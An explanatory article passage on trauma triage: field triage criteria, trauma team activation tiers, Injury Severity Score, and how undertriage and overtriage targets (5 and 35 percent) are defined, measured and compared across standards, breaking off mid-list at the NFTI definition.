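# Tolerating overtriage to keep undertriage low: trauma triage targets, how they are measured, and error budgets for AI agents' escalations

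## Field triage and its two kinds of error

Triage means sorting patients by how badly and how soon they need care. Field triage is the ambulance crew's decision, at the scene, about which hospital an injured patient should go to. Most injured people have minor or moderate injuries that an ordinary emergency department can treat. A minority need a trauma center, a hospital that keeps staff and equipment for severe injuries ready at all hours. The crew has only a few minutes, and no scanner, to work out which kind of patient it has. Crews make this decision often. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022), the current US guidance, describes injury as the most common reason for a 911 ambulance call.

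Undertriage occurs when a crew fails to take a seriously injured patient to a trauma center the patient needs, and overtriage occurs when it takes a patient to one unnecessarily. Hospital staff can then make the same errors when they decide how large a team should meet the ambulance.

An invented patient illustrates the two decisions. Another car hit a 40-year-old woman's car from the side and pushed the door 14 inches into the space where she was sitting. She climbed out on the passenger side. She is awake and answering questions, with pain under her left ribs, a systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) of 112, and a pulse of 96.

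### The crew's choice of hospital

US trauma centers are assigned levels that describe their resources. State or regional authorities designate them (StatPearls, *EMS, Trauma Center Designation*, 2023), and the American College of Surgeons, which writes the national standards, verifies them. A Level I center has a trauma surgeon in the building around the clock, trains residents, does research and admits at least 1,200 trauma patients a year, or 240 with severe injuries. A Level II center gives the same clinical care without the volume requirement. Level III centers have continuous general surgical cover and can manage most injured patients at first, but they have agreements to transfer the seriously injured to higher-level centers. Level IV centers, many of them rural, often lack that surgical cover. Level IV and V centers stabilize patients and transfer them. Geography limits which centers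 a patient can reach in time. Newgard and colleagues report that 84 to 88 percent of US residents are within 60 minutes of a Level I or II center, but the share is substantially lower by road alone.

The national field triage guideline dates from 1976, and expert panels have revised it every five to ten years. The 2021 version, the American College of Surgeons' *National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured Patients 2021* (2021), lists its criteria in two boxes on one page. Red criteria indicate a high risk of serious injury and include a penetrating wound to the head, neck or torso, a suspected pelvic fracture, inability to follow commands, and a systolic blood pressure below 90 in people aged 10 to 64 or below 110 from age 65. A patient who meets any one of them should go to the highest-level trauma center available in the region. Yellow criteria indicate a moderate risk and include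 a fall from more than 10 feet, ejection from a car, and an older adult's low fall with a significant blow to the head. A patient who meets only yellow criteria should preferably go to a trauma center, though not necessarily the highest-level one. Crews can also use their own judgment under the yellow criteria, which include the advice "If concerned, take to a trauma center."

The layout follows the order in which crews work. Earlier versions started with vital signs and reached the circumstances of the crash only at the third step. Almost 4,000 ambulance clinicians answered a survey before the revision. The American College of Surgeons' *2021 Field Triage Guidelines* (2022), a slide set, reports that in practice crews consider the crash first and base most decisions on it.

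The woman in the example meets no red criterion. She meets one yellow criterion, because the door came more than 12 inches into an occupied seat. Her crew takes her to the nearest trauma center, which is Level II.

### The hospital's choice of team

The field triage guideline does not cover trauma team activation, the call that assembles the hospital's trauma team before or when a patient arrives. Hospitals once tended to have a single team for every trauma patient. According to *Trauma team activation varies across Dutch emergency departments*, concern about overtriage and cost led to tiered responses in the 1990s, with a full team for severe injuries and a smaller one for minor injuries, which disrupted the rest of the hospital less. Some patients see only the emergency department's own staff.

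Each US trauma center writes its own criteria for activating its trauma team, subject to a national minimum. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) lists eight triggers that every center must include for its highest level of activation. These include a confirmed blood pressure below 90 in an adult, a gunshot wound to the neck, chest or abdomen, the emergency physician's discretion, and a score below 9 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades consciousness from 3 (no response) to 15 (fully alert). At Level I and II centers, the trauma surgeon must reach the bedside within 15 minutes of the patient's arrival in at least 80 percent of these activations.

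A limited team is smaller and can respond more slowly. Harbor-UCLA's *Trauma Team Activation (TTA) Criteria* (2023), a reference card for staff at a Los Angeles hospital, describes a limited team with no anesthesia staff, in which either the attending trauma surgeon or a senior trainee responds within 30 minutes. Its patients include those with a coma score of 9 to 13 or a limb injury that has compromised the blood supply. Hospitals can also upgrade a limited response to a full one. At the hospital in *Changing from a two-tiered to a one-tiered trauma team activation protocol*, staff did this when a patient met two or more of the criteria for the limited team, or when that team found that an apparently stable patient was not stable.

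The woman from the car meets none of the objective triggers on the national list. She gets a limited team unless the emergency physician is worried enough to use the discretion clause.

### Scoring the injuries afterwards

Whether either decision was an error depends on how badly hurt she turns out to be. The usual measure is the Injury Severity Score (ISS), which Baker and colleagues introduced in 1974. Most deaths after car crashes involved injuries to more than one part of the body, and *The Injury Severity Score Development and Potential Usefulness*, an early paper on the method, presents the ISS as a remedy for the lack of a scale for such patients.

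The calculation starts from the Abbreviated Injury Scale, on which 1 is a minor injury, 2 moderate, 3 serious, 4 severe and 5 critical. As *The injury severity score* sets out, the scorer takes the worst injury in each of six body regions (head or neck, face, chest, abdomen and pelvic contents, limbs and pelvic girdle, and external), keeps the three highest grades, squares them and adds them up:

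ISS = A² + B² + C²

If scans show that the woman has a severe abdominal injury (4), a serious chest injury (3) and a moderate arm fracture (2), her ISS is 16 + 9 + 4 = 29. The scale runs from 1 to 75, and a single injury of grade 6, the grade above critical, automatically scores 75. *Trauma scoring systems for evaluating trauma center triage criteria in older adults* notes, citing the surgeons' recommendation, that an ISS of 16 or more is the most common definition of major trauma. One severe injury reaches 16, and two serious injuries in different regions score 18 (9 + 9). Two serious injuries in the same region score only 9, because only one of them counts.

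The Injury Severity Score (ISS) can't be calculated at the roadside because it requires a full list of injuries, which doctors have only after imaging and sometimes after surgery. *Injury Severity Scoring* rules it out as a triage tool for this reason. People can use it only to evaluate triage decisions afterward.

The woman's ISS was 29, so her crew was right to take her to the trauma center, but the hospital's use of a limited team counts as undertriage. Had the scans shown a bruised chest (1) and a broken wrist (2), her ISS would have been 5, and the trip to the trauma center would probably count as overtriage, even though the crew followed the guideline exactly. Undertriage and overtriage describe how a decision turned out, not whether anyone broke a rule.

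### Counting the errors

Analysts can learn little about a system from one case, so they count many in a two-by-two table. The numbers here are invented.

| | Seriously injured | Not seriously injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken to a trauma center | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Taken to another hospital | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all patients who are seriously injured, here 100 of 1,000, or 10 percent. Sensitivity is the share of seriously injured patients whom crews took to a trauma center, 80 of 100, or 80 percent. The other 20 percent is the missed fraction. Specificity is the share of patients without serious injuries whom crews took elsewhere, 720 of 900, or 80 percent, which leaves a false-positive rate of 20 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of patients taken to a trauma center who were seriously injured, 80 of 260, or 31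 percent.

Crews in this example sort four out of five patients correctly in each column, yet more than two thirds of the people they bring to the trauma center did not need it, because patients without serious injuries outnumber the others nine to one. If prevalence fell to 5 percent and the crews were just as accurate, positive predictive value would drop to 17 percent (40 of 230). Writers use "overtriage" for both the 180 of 900 and the 180 of 260, so an overtriage percentage is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

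For the 2011 guideline, a new criterion needed a positive predictive value of at least 20 percent. The 2021 panel dropped this rule because, as Newgard and colleagues explain, positive predictive value depends on prevalence and does not carry over from one study to another. One of the measures the panel chose instead was the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. A sign with a ratio of 1 is useless because it is equally common in seriously injured patients and in everyone else. The panel wanted a ratio of at least 2.

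### Why the two errors do not weigh the same

A seriously injured patient who goes to the wrong hospital, or is treated by a limited team, may die from the delay in reaching a surgeon. Calling a full team for a patient with minor injuries uses the hospital's money and staff time. *Effectiveness of a two-tiered trauma team activation system* draws the same contrast but cautions that activations use resources that other patients may need. Overtriage is therefore less harmful per case, but it can still harm patients, particularly when the same surgeons are needed in an operating room.

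The argument depends on trauma centers saving lives. The best-known evidence that they do is *A national evaluation of the effect of trauma-center care on mortality* (MacKenzie, Rivara and colleagues, 2006). The researchers compared patients aged 18 to 84 with moderate to severe injuries at 18 Level I trauma centers and 51 hospitals without a trauma center, in 14 states. Because the two kinds of hospital receive different patients, they weighted the data to balance the differences they could observe. After weighting, in-hospital mortality was 7.6 percent at the trauma centers and 9.5 percent elsewhere, a relative reduction of 20 percent. At one year, mortality was 10.4 percent and 13.8 percent, a relative reduction of 25 percent.

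The absolute gap in one-year mortality is 3.4 percentage points, or roughly one death avoided for every 29 patients treated at a trauma center. Most patients in the study would have survived at either kind of hospital. The estimate is also imprecise (the 95 percent confidence interval for the in-hospital relative risk runs from 0.66 to 0.98), and statistical weighting cannot remove differences that the researchers did not record. But the benefit appeared mainly among the more severely injured. The case for weighting undertriage more heavily than overtriage depends on this pattern, because it means that undertriage harms the patients with the most to gain from a trauma center, while those with lesser injuries lose little by going elsewhere.

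The case for high-level trauma centers is weaker for older adults, since some studies found lower mortality there and others found no effect. According to Newgard and colleagues, the prevailing view is that seriously injured older people should be treated in trauma centers until the evidence is clearer. More recent Dutch data do not settle the question. In *Is level 1 trauma care necessary for all severely injured older patients?*, van Ameijden, Boele van Hensbroek and colleagues (2025) examined 10,899 patients aged 70 and over with an ISS of 16 or more. In-hospital mortality was 33.1 percent among those who went first to a major trauma center and 22.7 percent among those who went to another hospital.

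That almost certainly does not mean that major centers do harm. About 28 percent of the patients at major centers arrived with a coma score of 8 or less, against about 8 percent at the other hospitals, and far more had an ISS of 25 or above. Crews had recognized the worst cases and taken them to the major centers. The comparison cannot show how any given patient would have fared at the other kind of hospital. This gap in the evidence matters because undertriage is highest among older adults. Van Ameijden and colleagues argue that the choice of hospital should take account of frailty and quality of life as well as survival.

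### Why reducing one error increases the other

No sign is present in nearly all seriously injured patients and in hardly anyone else, so crews have to trade one kind of error against the other. Researchers who pooled 17 studies found that a systolic pressure below 90 has a sensitivity of 19 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. Its likelihood ratio is 0.19 / 0.05 = 3.8, well above the panel's minimum, which makes low pressure good evidence of serious injury. Yet among the 1,000 invented patients it would pick out only 19 of the 100 who are seriously injured, along with 45 of the 900 who are not. Because it would miss the other 81 seriously injured patients, a normal pressure is very poor evidence against serious injury.

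The remedy is to use many criteria and act on any one of them. A breathing rate below 10 or above 29 has a pooled sensitivity of 13 percent and a specificity of 96 percent. If the two signs occurred independently within each group of patients, a crew acting on either would catch 1 − (0.81 × 0.87), or about 30 percent, of the seriously injured. Specificity would fall to 0.95 × 0.96, or about 91 percent, so false alarms would rise from 45 to 79. Patients in shock often show both signs, so the real gain is smaller. Each added criterion can catch more serious cases but can also bring in more minor ones.

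Moving a threshold has a similar effect. In older adults, a systolic pressure below 90 mmHg identifies only 4 to 5 percent of the seriously injured. Raising the cutoff to 110 identifies 13 to 29 percent, with specificity of 83 to 93 percent. The panel accepted the higher cutoff for people aged 65 and over but kept 90 for younger adults to preserve specificity.

Together, the injury patterns and vital signs that now make up the red box identify fewer than half of seriously injured patients, so the guideline also needs the less specific yellow criteria, and how broadly to apply those is a judgment. Ground-level falls can kill older people, but they are so common that their likelihood ratio is only 1.2 to 1.9. The panel feared that counting every such fall would cause a large increase in overtriage, so it left low falls to the crew's judgment and added the condition of a significant head impact.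 This will spare many trips to a trauma center and will presumably miss some serious injuries. Trauma systems have generally made the opposite choice, accepting more overtriage to keep undertriage low. Newgard and colleagues give the targets as at most 35 percent overtriage and at most 5 percent undertriage.

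## What the published standards ask for

The targets of 5 and 35 percent match figures in *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient*, the manual that the American College of Surgeons uses to verify trauma centers. The College first published the manual in 1976 and has run its verification program since 1987. The sixth edition, published in 2014, states the targets most fully, in a chapter on care before the patient reaches a hospital.

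In that chapter, the College prioritizes reducing undertriage and tolerates overtriage in ordinary times. But in disasters and mass casualty events, overtriage can reduce survival, and the College wants it kept to a minimum.

### Two definitions of undertriage

The 2014 chapter tells trauma systems to set acceptable rates of undertriage and overtriage and to monitor both. It says the acceptable undertriage rate depends on how a system defines the patients who need a trauma center, and it offers two ways to define them.

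In the first method, reviewers identify every potentially preventable death from injury in the region, then count as undertriaged the patients whom a crew had taken to a hospital that is not a trauma center. The target is 1 percent or less. The second method counts every patient with an ISS of 16 or more whom a crew took to such a hospital, whether or not the patient survived. For this method, the acceptable rate "could be as high as 5 percent."

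The 1% target for preventable deaths may well be looser than the 5% target for patients taken to the wrong hospital. A patient with an ISS of 20 who goes to a community hospital and recovers counts as an error only under the 5% target. If both percentages are shares of all seriously injured patients, then for every 100 such patients, the 1% target allows one preventable death and the 5% target allows five patients in the wrong hospital. The two are equally strict only if one in five of those misdirected patients dies preventably, and the 1% target is looser if fewer do.

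The risk appears much lower in the national evaluation by MacKenzie and colleagues, which found a one-year mortality gap of 3.4 percentage points. With that gap, about one extra death would be expected if crews took 29 of every 100 seriously injured patients to the wrong hospital. It would probably take fewer than 29, since the most severely injured gain more from a trauma center than the study's average patient did. Reviewers who judge deaths case by case also will not reproduce a statistical difference exactly.

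The calculation also requires assuming a denominator for the 1 percent target, because the chapter does not state one. In the invented table of 1,000 patients, crews took 20 of the 100 seriously injured to other hospitals. With MacKenzie's mortality rates, about 11 of the 100 would die within a year, and about 0.7 of those deaths would be due to the choice of hospital. That is 0.7 percent of the seriously injured, which meets the target, but 6 percent of the deaths, which far exceeds it.

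The chapter is also inconsistent about which hospitals count as the wrong destination. An early passage describes undertriage as taking severely injured patients to "lower-level trauma centers or other acute care facilities," but the two methods count only hospitals that are not trauma centers. If the crew in the earlier example had taken the woman with an ISS of 29 to a Level III center, she would count as undertriaged under the early passage but not under either method.

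The undertriage target is the only triage figure that appears in a numbered requirement, CD 3–3, which calls for rigorous review of both undertriage and overtriage rates "to attain the optimal goal of less than 5 percent undertriage." The requirement is to evaluate the rates, so 5 percent is a goal rather than a pass mark.

### A different yardstick for overtriage

The chapter calculates overtriage by dividing the number of patients who turned out not to have major trauma by the number whom crews took to the trauma center. Its example definition of major trauma, from the Major Trauma Outcome Study, is much broader than an ISS of 16. It includes anyone who died, stayed in the hospital for more than 48 hours, or went to intensive care or the operating room. The chapter reports that "most agree" on 25 to 35 percent as an acceptable range. It cites no study and shows no calculation for that range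 or for the 1 and 5 percent figures.

The best-known pair of targets therefore combines two definitions of a serious case. In the invented table, crews took 260 patients to a trauma center, and 180 of them had an ISS below 16, so overtriage by that standard was 69 percent. Suppose 100 of those 180 met the broader definition because they stayed for three days or needed an operation, and all 80 patients with higher scores met it too. Overtriage would then include only the remaining 80 of the 260 patients, or 31 percent, which is within the accepted range, even though the crews made the same decisions.

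*Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®*, a three-year study at a Swiss trauma center, applied the narrower definition, an ISS above 15, to both figures. It found 76 percent overtriage in the hospital's trauma team calls, which the researchers judged too high against the College's recommendation. Part of the gap probably comes from the definition, but the study's figures aren't enough to determine how much.

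### The older, looser ranges

The College previously accepted more of both errors. In *Triage of the Trauma Patient*, a guideline from the Eastern Association for the Surgery of Trauma, Barraco, Chiu and colleagues (2010) wrote that the College's triage scheme was based on 5 to 10 percent undertriage and 30 to 50 percent overtriage. The Swiss study attributes the same ranges to the College's 2006 recommendations and dates the change to 2014. In the 2006 edition, the College also published a revised triage scheme from an expert panel that CDC, the US public health agency, had first convened with the College in 2005.

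Barraco and colleagues report the ranges without deriving them, and they doubted that the field had the evidence to derive them. They reviewed 132 papers and graded the usable ones, which included 36 studies with prospective or otherwise reliable data, 52 retrospective studies and no randomized trials. They could not compare the results because the papers defined major trauma in so many ways. They called for an agreed definition before any further research and asked what should count as a significant missed injury. The ranges therefore most likely came from expert judgment.

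The 2014 edition tightened both targets at once, which is odd because reducing one error usually increases the other. The 2014 chapter does not explain the change. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them seriously injured, the loosest of the older targets allowed crews to miss 10 serious cases and bring in 90 patients unnecessarily, with overtriage measured as a share of the patients taken to a trauma center. The newer limits allow 5 missed cases and about 51 unnecessary trips. Crews can't make both improvements just by being more or less cautious. They would need signs that better separate the two groups of patients, or the system would need a broader definition of a serious case.

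### How later authors restate the targets

In the 2021 national guideline, Newgard and colleagues keep the 5 percent target for undertriage but replace the 25 to 35 percent range for overtriage with a ceiling of 35 percent. This loses the useful lower limit, since very low overtriage can be a sign that crews are missing serious cases.

The denominator for overtriage seems to have changed as well. In 2014 the College divided by the patients who arrived at the trauma center. Newgard and colleagues describe overtriage as the percentage of patients with minor to moderate injuries whom crews take to trauma centers unnecessarily, which, read literally, is the false-positive rate. In the invented population of 1,000, a 35 percent false-positive rate allows 315 unnecessary trips (35 percent of the 900 patients without serious injuries). If crews find 95 of the 100 serious cases, 35 percent with the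 2014 denominator allows about 51 unnecessary trips, about a sixth as many.

The definition of serious injury is also less fixed than it was. Because studies differ so much, the 2021 panel accepted any of several definitions in its evidence review, including an ISS of 16 or more, the use of critical resources such as certain operations, and death in the hospital. Which patients make up 5 percent of the seriously injured therefore depends on the definition used.

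Other papers vary the targets further. *Inter-hospital transfer of polytrauma and severe traumatic brain injury patients*, a study of Swiss registry data, states that overtriage "should not exceed 25–35%," so it is unclear whether a rate of 30 percent passes. For undertriage, the study compares the 5 percent target with the 26 percent of patients at major trauma centers who had first gone to a regional hospital. As its authors acknowledge, that figure leaves out patients who stayed at the regional hospital, so the real rate may be higher.

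*Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index Multiplied by the Glasgow Coma Scale* used the targets to choose a threshold for a score for predicting which injured children would die in the hospital. The score combines blood pressure, heart rate and level of consciousness. The researchers defined undertriage as the share of deaths the score missed, and overtriage as the false-positive rate. They tested cutoffs in steps of 0.1, added up how far each one exceeded 5 percent undertriage and 35 percent overtriage, and chose the cutoff with the smallest total.

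As a side effect of that procedure, once a setting exceeds both limits, an extra percentage point of undertriage counts exactly as much as one of overtriage. The unequal limits reflect a preference for avoiding missed cases, but that preference no longer applies beyond them.

### Targets and criteria in the 2021 guideline

The 2021 panel judged each criterion on its own evidence, rather than starting from the 5 and 35 percent targets and looking for criteria that would achieve them. To qualify, a new criterion needed either a likelihood ratio of at least 2 or an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve of at least 0.60. That area is the probability that a randomly chosen seriously injured patient looks worse on the criterion than a randomly chosen patient without serious injuries, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The panel could remove a criterion that had no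 supporting evidence, or one that had almost no predictive value in several studies (a ratio of 1.0 to 1.5, or an area of 0.50 to 0.55).

Neither rule includes the targets, and a criterion can pass while falling far short of them. A sign present in 20 percent of seriously injured patients and 10 percent of the others has a likelihood ratio of exactly 2. Among the 1,000 invented patients, it is present in 20 who are seriously injured and 90 who are not, so 82 percent of the patients sent to a trauma center because of it go there unnecessarily. Reducing that share to 35 percent at the same prevalence would require a ratio of about 17. The panel classed any ratio of 10 or more as a large effect. If the 35 percent is a false-positive rate, however, a set of criteria that finds 95 percent of serious cases needs a ratio of only 2.7 (0.95 / 0.35).

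The panel expected the combined list to make up for what single signs miss, and reducing undertriage was one of its stated aims. But the targets are for judging a trauma system's results, and a crew may not meet them even if it follows the guideline correctly. Newgard and colleagues exclude mass casualty events from the guideline's scope.

### What is in force now

The American College of Surgeons replaced the 2014 edition of its trauma center standards with the 2022 Standards, last revised in July 2025. Standard 7.2 requires every verified center to have a written performance improvement plan with a minimum list of audit filters, which are events or rates that prompt a review. One filter is the accuracy of the center's trauma team activation protocols, listed with "over and under triage rates". Another is whether crews complied with the regional triage criteria. The standard sets no acceptable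 percentage for either filter.

The College sets percentages for some other requirements in the same manual. For example, centers must screen at least 80 percent of admitted patients over age 12 for alcohol misuse and complete 80 percent of registry records within 60 days of discharge. For triage errors, Standard 7.2 instead requires a center to know its rates and review its cases. A bad rate could still count against a center at a site visit, because the College's reviewers may consider factors that the manual does not list.

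The American College of Surgeons' *VRC 2022 Standards Q&As* supports this reading. Asked whether standards that were not carried over from the earlier manual, such as the undertriage requirements, still apply, the College tells hospitals to use only the 2022 version. It adds that many of the old requirements remain as audit filters, and that the filter for activation accuracy should flag both undertriage and overtriage for review. So keeping undertriage below 5 percent is no longer a verification requirement for Level I to III centers, though papers still cite it. The College still uses the 2014 manual's criteria for Level IV centers.

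The new filter also covers a different decision, whether to activate the trauma team. The two undertriage methods of 2014 dealt with seriously injured patients whom crews took to the wrong hospital. A trauma center's audit of its own team activations misses those patients because they never arrived. The preventable-death method has a partial successor that also misses them. Centers must review every trauma death of their own and record whether there was an opportunity for improvement, but the College sets no limit on the share of deaths that may have had one.

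State rules add to the national ones. Pennsylvania law requires the state's trauma standards, with few exceptions, to be at least as demanding as the College's current manual. The Pennsylvania Trauma Systems Foundation, which accredits the state's centers, revised its rules in August 2026. Its *Standards of Accreditation* (2026) require each adult Level I to III center to track its overtriage and undertriage rates over time. Centers must use at least the matrix method, with the same formulas that the College printed in 2014, and the foundation recommends a second measure based on the treatment patients needed. The list of required indicators does not include the College's 2014 target or any other target for either rate.

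The state does limit undertriage more strictly inside the hospital. Its minimum criteria for the highest-level activation include any penetrating wound to the head, neck, chest or abdomen, or to a limb above the elbow or knee, while the College's list covers only gunshot wounds to the neck, chest or abdomen. PTSF requires activation when a patient meets any criterion, and the attending physician or team leader may not decline it. An emergency physician may still call the full team for a patient who meets none of the criteria. These rules reduce undertriage but lead to some overtriage.

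According to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*, the Dutch Health Care Institute recommends a maximum of 10 percent undertriage, the upper end of the College's older range. The study adds that there is no universal agreement on how much overtriage is acceptable. Whether the Dutch limit is twice as lenient as 5 percent depends on which hospitals count as the right destination. If only the highest-level centers do, a seriously injured patient in a lower-level trauma center counts as undertriaged under the Dutch limit, but the College's 2014 ISS method would not have counted that patient at all.

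## Deciding which patients needed the full response

A trauma system can count its triage errors only if it has a rule for which patients needed a trauma center, or the full team on arrival. This rule is called a reference standard, and reviewers apply it afterwards, when they know the diagnoses, treatment and outcome.

In September 2019, 17 British clinicians met for a day to write such a standard for the UK. *Injured patients who would benefit from expedited major trauma centre care* (Fuller, Keating and colleagues, 2021) describes the result. The panel distinguished between how badly hurt a patient is, how likely the patient is to die, and whether faster care at a major trauma center would help. A patient with a fatal injury such as decapitation has major trauma, but no hospital can help. The panel chose benefit as its criterion, which fits the purpose of triage. But every standard in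 use relies on a substitute for benefit, because nobody can observe it in one patient without seeing the same person treated both ways.

### One patient, several verdicts

The woman from the car crash had an ISS of 29, and a limited team met her. Suppose her severe abdominal injury was a torn spleen. Her surgeons watched her on a monitored ward, and she went home after six days without needing a transfusion or an operation.

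| Reference standard | Was the limited team an error? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ISS of 16 or more | Yes | Her score was 29 |
| Emergency treatment | No | She had no transfusion, emergency operation or intensive care |
| Death | No | She survived |
| The broader definition in the College's 2014 manual | Yes | She stayed more than 48 hours |
| The hospital's own activation criteria | No | She met none of the objective triggers |

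The last row is a method some hospitals use. Washington State Department of Health's *Undertriage Calculation Methods* (2021) gives it as the manual calculation, which takes the patients who met the hospital's activation criteria and finds the share who got no activation. This measures compliance with the criteria, so a hospital whose criteria were far too narrow could still get a perfect score.

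### What the single standards capture and miss

The ISS is popular because registry staff can compute it from coded diagnoses and the result is hard to dispute. The cutoff also has some basis in data. In *Calculating trauma triage precision*, Lossius, Rehn and colleagues (2012) trace it to the Major Trauma Outcome Study, in which a score above 15 was associated with a risk of death of at least 10 percent.

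The score's main weakness is that it measures damage but not urgency. Two patients with the same score can need very different treatment at very different speeds. *Evaluation of a trauma team activation protocol revision* calls it a "small paradox" that the most precise activation criteria are physiological, such as low blood pressure, yet hospitals grade them against an anatomical score.

A German registry study, *ISS alone, is not sufficient to correctly assign patients post hoc* (Waydhas, Bieler and colleagues, 2020), gives an idea of how often damage and urgency diverge among 58,723 patients whom trauma teams had treated. Of the 34,802 who had abnormal vital signs or needed a life-saving procedure, 29.1 percent had an ISS below 16. Of the patients with an ISS of 16 or more, 24.4 percent met neither criterion. The paper gives a mortality of 8.1 percent for the low-scoring patients with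 urgent needs, but that looks like a mistake, because the 525 deaths it reports among 10,125 such patients come to about 5 percent.

The 29 percent may overstate the problem, because the list of life-saving procedures included any chest tube. Waydhas and colleagues acknowledge that doctors sometimes insert one for a collapsed lung that does not threaten life. But *Attempting to validate the overtriage/undertriage matrix at a Level I trauma center* (Davis, Dirks and colleagues, 2017) cites an American review of 814 patients from 1990 in which a similar share of the patients who needed an intervention, 28 percent, had an ISS below 15.

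A standard based on treatment reflects that urgency because it includes a patient with a single bleeding wound and a modest ISS who needs immediate surgery. But treatment also depends on the hospital's habits. Fuller and colleagues give the example of spleen injuries that most major trauma centers would leave to heal, but that surgeons elsewhere may treat by removing the spleen unnecessarily. If the woman's surgeon had done that in the first hour, sending the limited team would have counted as an error under a treatment standard, although her injury was the same. Treatment standards also miss patients who benefit from better monitoring or resuscitation but never have a listed procedure.

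Death is the least ambiguous of the three and probably the worst to use alone. It leaves out patients who needed the full team and were saved by it, and it counts patients whom no team could have saved. Death is also rare. Only 80 of the 1,384 patients in the study by Lossius and colleagues died within 30 days, which leaves few cases for computing a rate.

### Combining them

Most recent proposals combine several kinds of evidence. A patient can meet the UK standard with a time-critical intervention, one of a list of specific injuries, or several lesser injuries that add up to an ISS of 16 or more. The standard then excludes patients who could not benefit from the treatment or would not want it, including those with unsurvivable injuries, a relevant advance directive, or frailty comparable to that of a nursing home resident. The researchers consulted patients and members of the public, who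 agreed about frailty but disagreed about whether age alone should count.

The frailty exclusion is defensible, but undertriage is highest among older adults, so excluding the frailest of them will tend to lower the undertriage rate even if crews do nothing differently.

Broad combinations of criteria miss very few deaths, but they also select most patients. *Evaluation of a standardized instrument for post hoc analysis of trauma-team-activation-criteria* applied 18 criteria from a German expert catalogue to 75,613 registry patients. Only 31 of the 8,451 patients who died met none of them. But 79.1 percent of all the patients met at least one, which would class them as needing a trauma team. Experts also disagree about which criteria to include. In *Survey on worldwide trauma team activation requirement*, which covered 37 countries, agreement passed 75 percent for only 12 of 20 proposed criteria.

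### One hospital under eight definitions

Lossius and colleagues tested how much the definition of major trauma matters by recalculating both error rates under eight definitions, using 1,384 patients admitted to Stavanger University Hospital in Norway from 2004 to 2008. The hospital had one large trauma team, which each patient either got or did not get. Undertriage here is the missed fraction, and overtriage is the share of team activations that went to patients without major trauma. Five of the eight definitions show the pattern.

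| Definition of major trauma | Patients who met it | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS above 15 | 470 | 23.4% | 66.9% |
| New Injury Severity Score above 15 | 585 | 28.4% | 61.5% |
| Death within 30 days, or a penetrating wound to the head, neck, trunk, upper arm or thigh | 132 | 12.9% | 89.4% |
| The same, or more than two days in intensive care | 313 | 15.3% | 75.7% |
| Any of these, with the ISS | 539 | 23.6% | 62.2% |

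The New Injury Severity Score uses a patient's three worst injuries even when they are in the same body region. Two serious chest injuries therefore score 18 instead of 9, so more patients pass the cutoff.

Every row describes the same decisions about the same people. Undertriage more than halves from the second row to the third because the narrower definition excludes most of the patients the hospital had missed. Overtriage rises to 89 percent because the definition also excludes hundreds of badly hurt survivors whom the team had met. A narrow definition thus makes a hospital appear to miss few serious cases but overuse its full team.

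Lossius and colleagues concluded that the choice between the two injury scores made no significant difference and recommended the newer one. They counted a difference as significant only if the two confidence intervals did not overlap, which is a strict test, particularly when both figures come from the same patients. For a hospital with a 5 percent limit on undertriage, a 5-percentage-point difference between scoring systems is as large as the limit itself.

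### Patients with high scores and no full team

The best-known challenge to the ISS as a standard comes from a Level I center in Fresno, California. Davis and colleagues reviewed 7,031 patients from 2013 to 2015, of whom 2,282 had an ISS of 16 or more. By that standard, all of these patients needed the full team, but 1,256 (55 percent) did not get it. A limited team met 378, and a senior surgical trainee saw the other 878 in consultation within 30 minutes.

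| Patients with an ISS of 16 or more | Full team (1,026) | Limited team (378) | Consultation (878) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median coma score | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Median systolic pressure | 104 | 124 | 132 |
| Transfusion within 24 hours | 50% | 14% | 2% |
| Abdominal surgery | 24% | 9% | 3% |
| Skull opened to operate on the brain | 13% | 15% | 12% |
| Intensive care | 72% | 51% | 31% |
| Died | 32% | 7% | 3% |

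One reading is that the score mislabels patients. Overall mortality among the 1,256 was about 4.5 percent, less than half the risk used to justify the cutoff. If most of them never needed a surgeon waiting when they arrived, the hospital made far fewer errors than the ISS indicates, and the remedy is a better standard.

On the other reading, the patients were badly injured and staff correctly judged who needed the full team at once. Staff had followed the activation criteria in 99 percent of cases. Davis and colleagues also checked for harm from delay. Of the 58 abdominal operations in the group without a full team, 14 were late by the hospital's definition. The researchers found good reasons for 11 of those delays. Only one of the other three patients had low blood pressure, and that patient's operation began a minute past the one-hour limit.

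These readings are compatible, and Davis and colleagues more or less hold both. But their comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because hospitals call the full team for low blood pressure, a low coma score or a gunshot wound, so the patients who get it are bound to be sicker on average. The comparison shows that the criteria identify very sick patients, but not that nobody else needed the team. Brain surgery was about as common without the full team as with it, and 57 of the 1,256 patients died. The published results cover delayed operations but don't examine those deaths individually. The registry also recorded only the highest level of response each patient received, so a patient who started with a limited team, deteriorated and then got the full team would appear as a correct full activation.

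In the same data, the score also erred in the other direction. Of the 848 patients who had a full team and an ISS below 16, and so counted as overtriage, 112 died. A hundred of those 112 had arrived dead or dying, and doctors never completed their diagnostic work-ups. Their scores were probably low because nobody had listed all their injuries.

*Injury Severity Score Precision for Determining Undertriage in Trauma Consultation Patients* (Dunham, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar gap at a center in Ohio. Among high-scoring patients, 24.8 percent of those with a full team died, compared with 5.5 percent of those without one. Even so, 52 percent of the patients without a full team died, spent at least two days in intensive care or stayed in the hospital for more than five days. Many of them were clearly not minor cases, though a long stay does not prove that a full team would have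 helped.

The favorable reading of Fresno also depends on staff following the criteria, and compliance varies. *Trauma undertriage at a University Hospital in North Norway* reports that 63 percent of undertriaged patients at a hospital in Tromsø had met at least one national criterion for trauma team activation but got no team. These look like ordinary misses, whatever faults the score has.

### Need For Trauma Intervention and the combined tool

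American hospitals have a widely used treatment standard called Need For Trauma Intervention (NFTI). As Harrigan, Boremski and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of nonphysician, technology-guided alert level selection on rates of appropriate trauma*, describe it, a patient meets the standard if any of these occurs:

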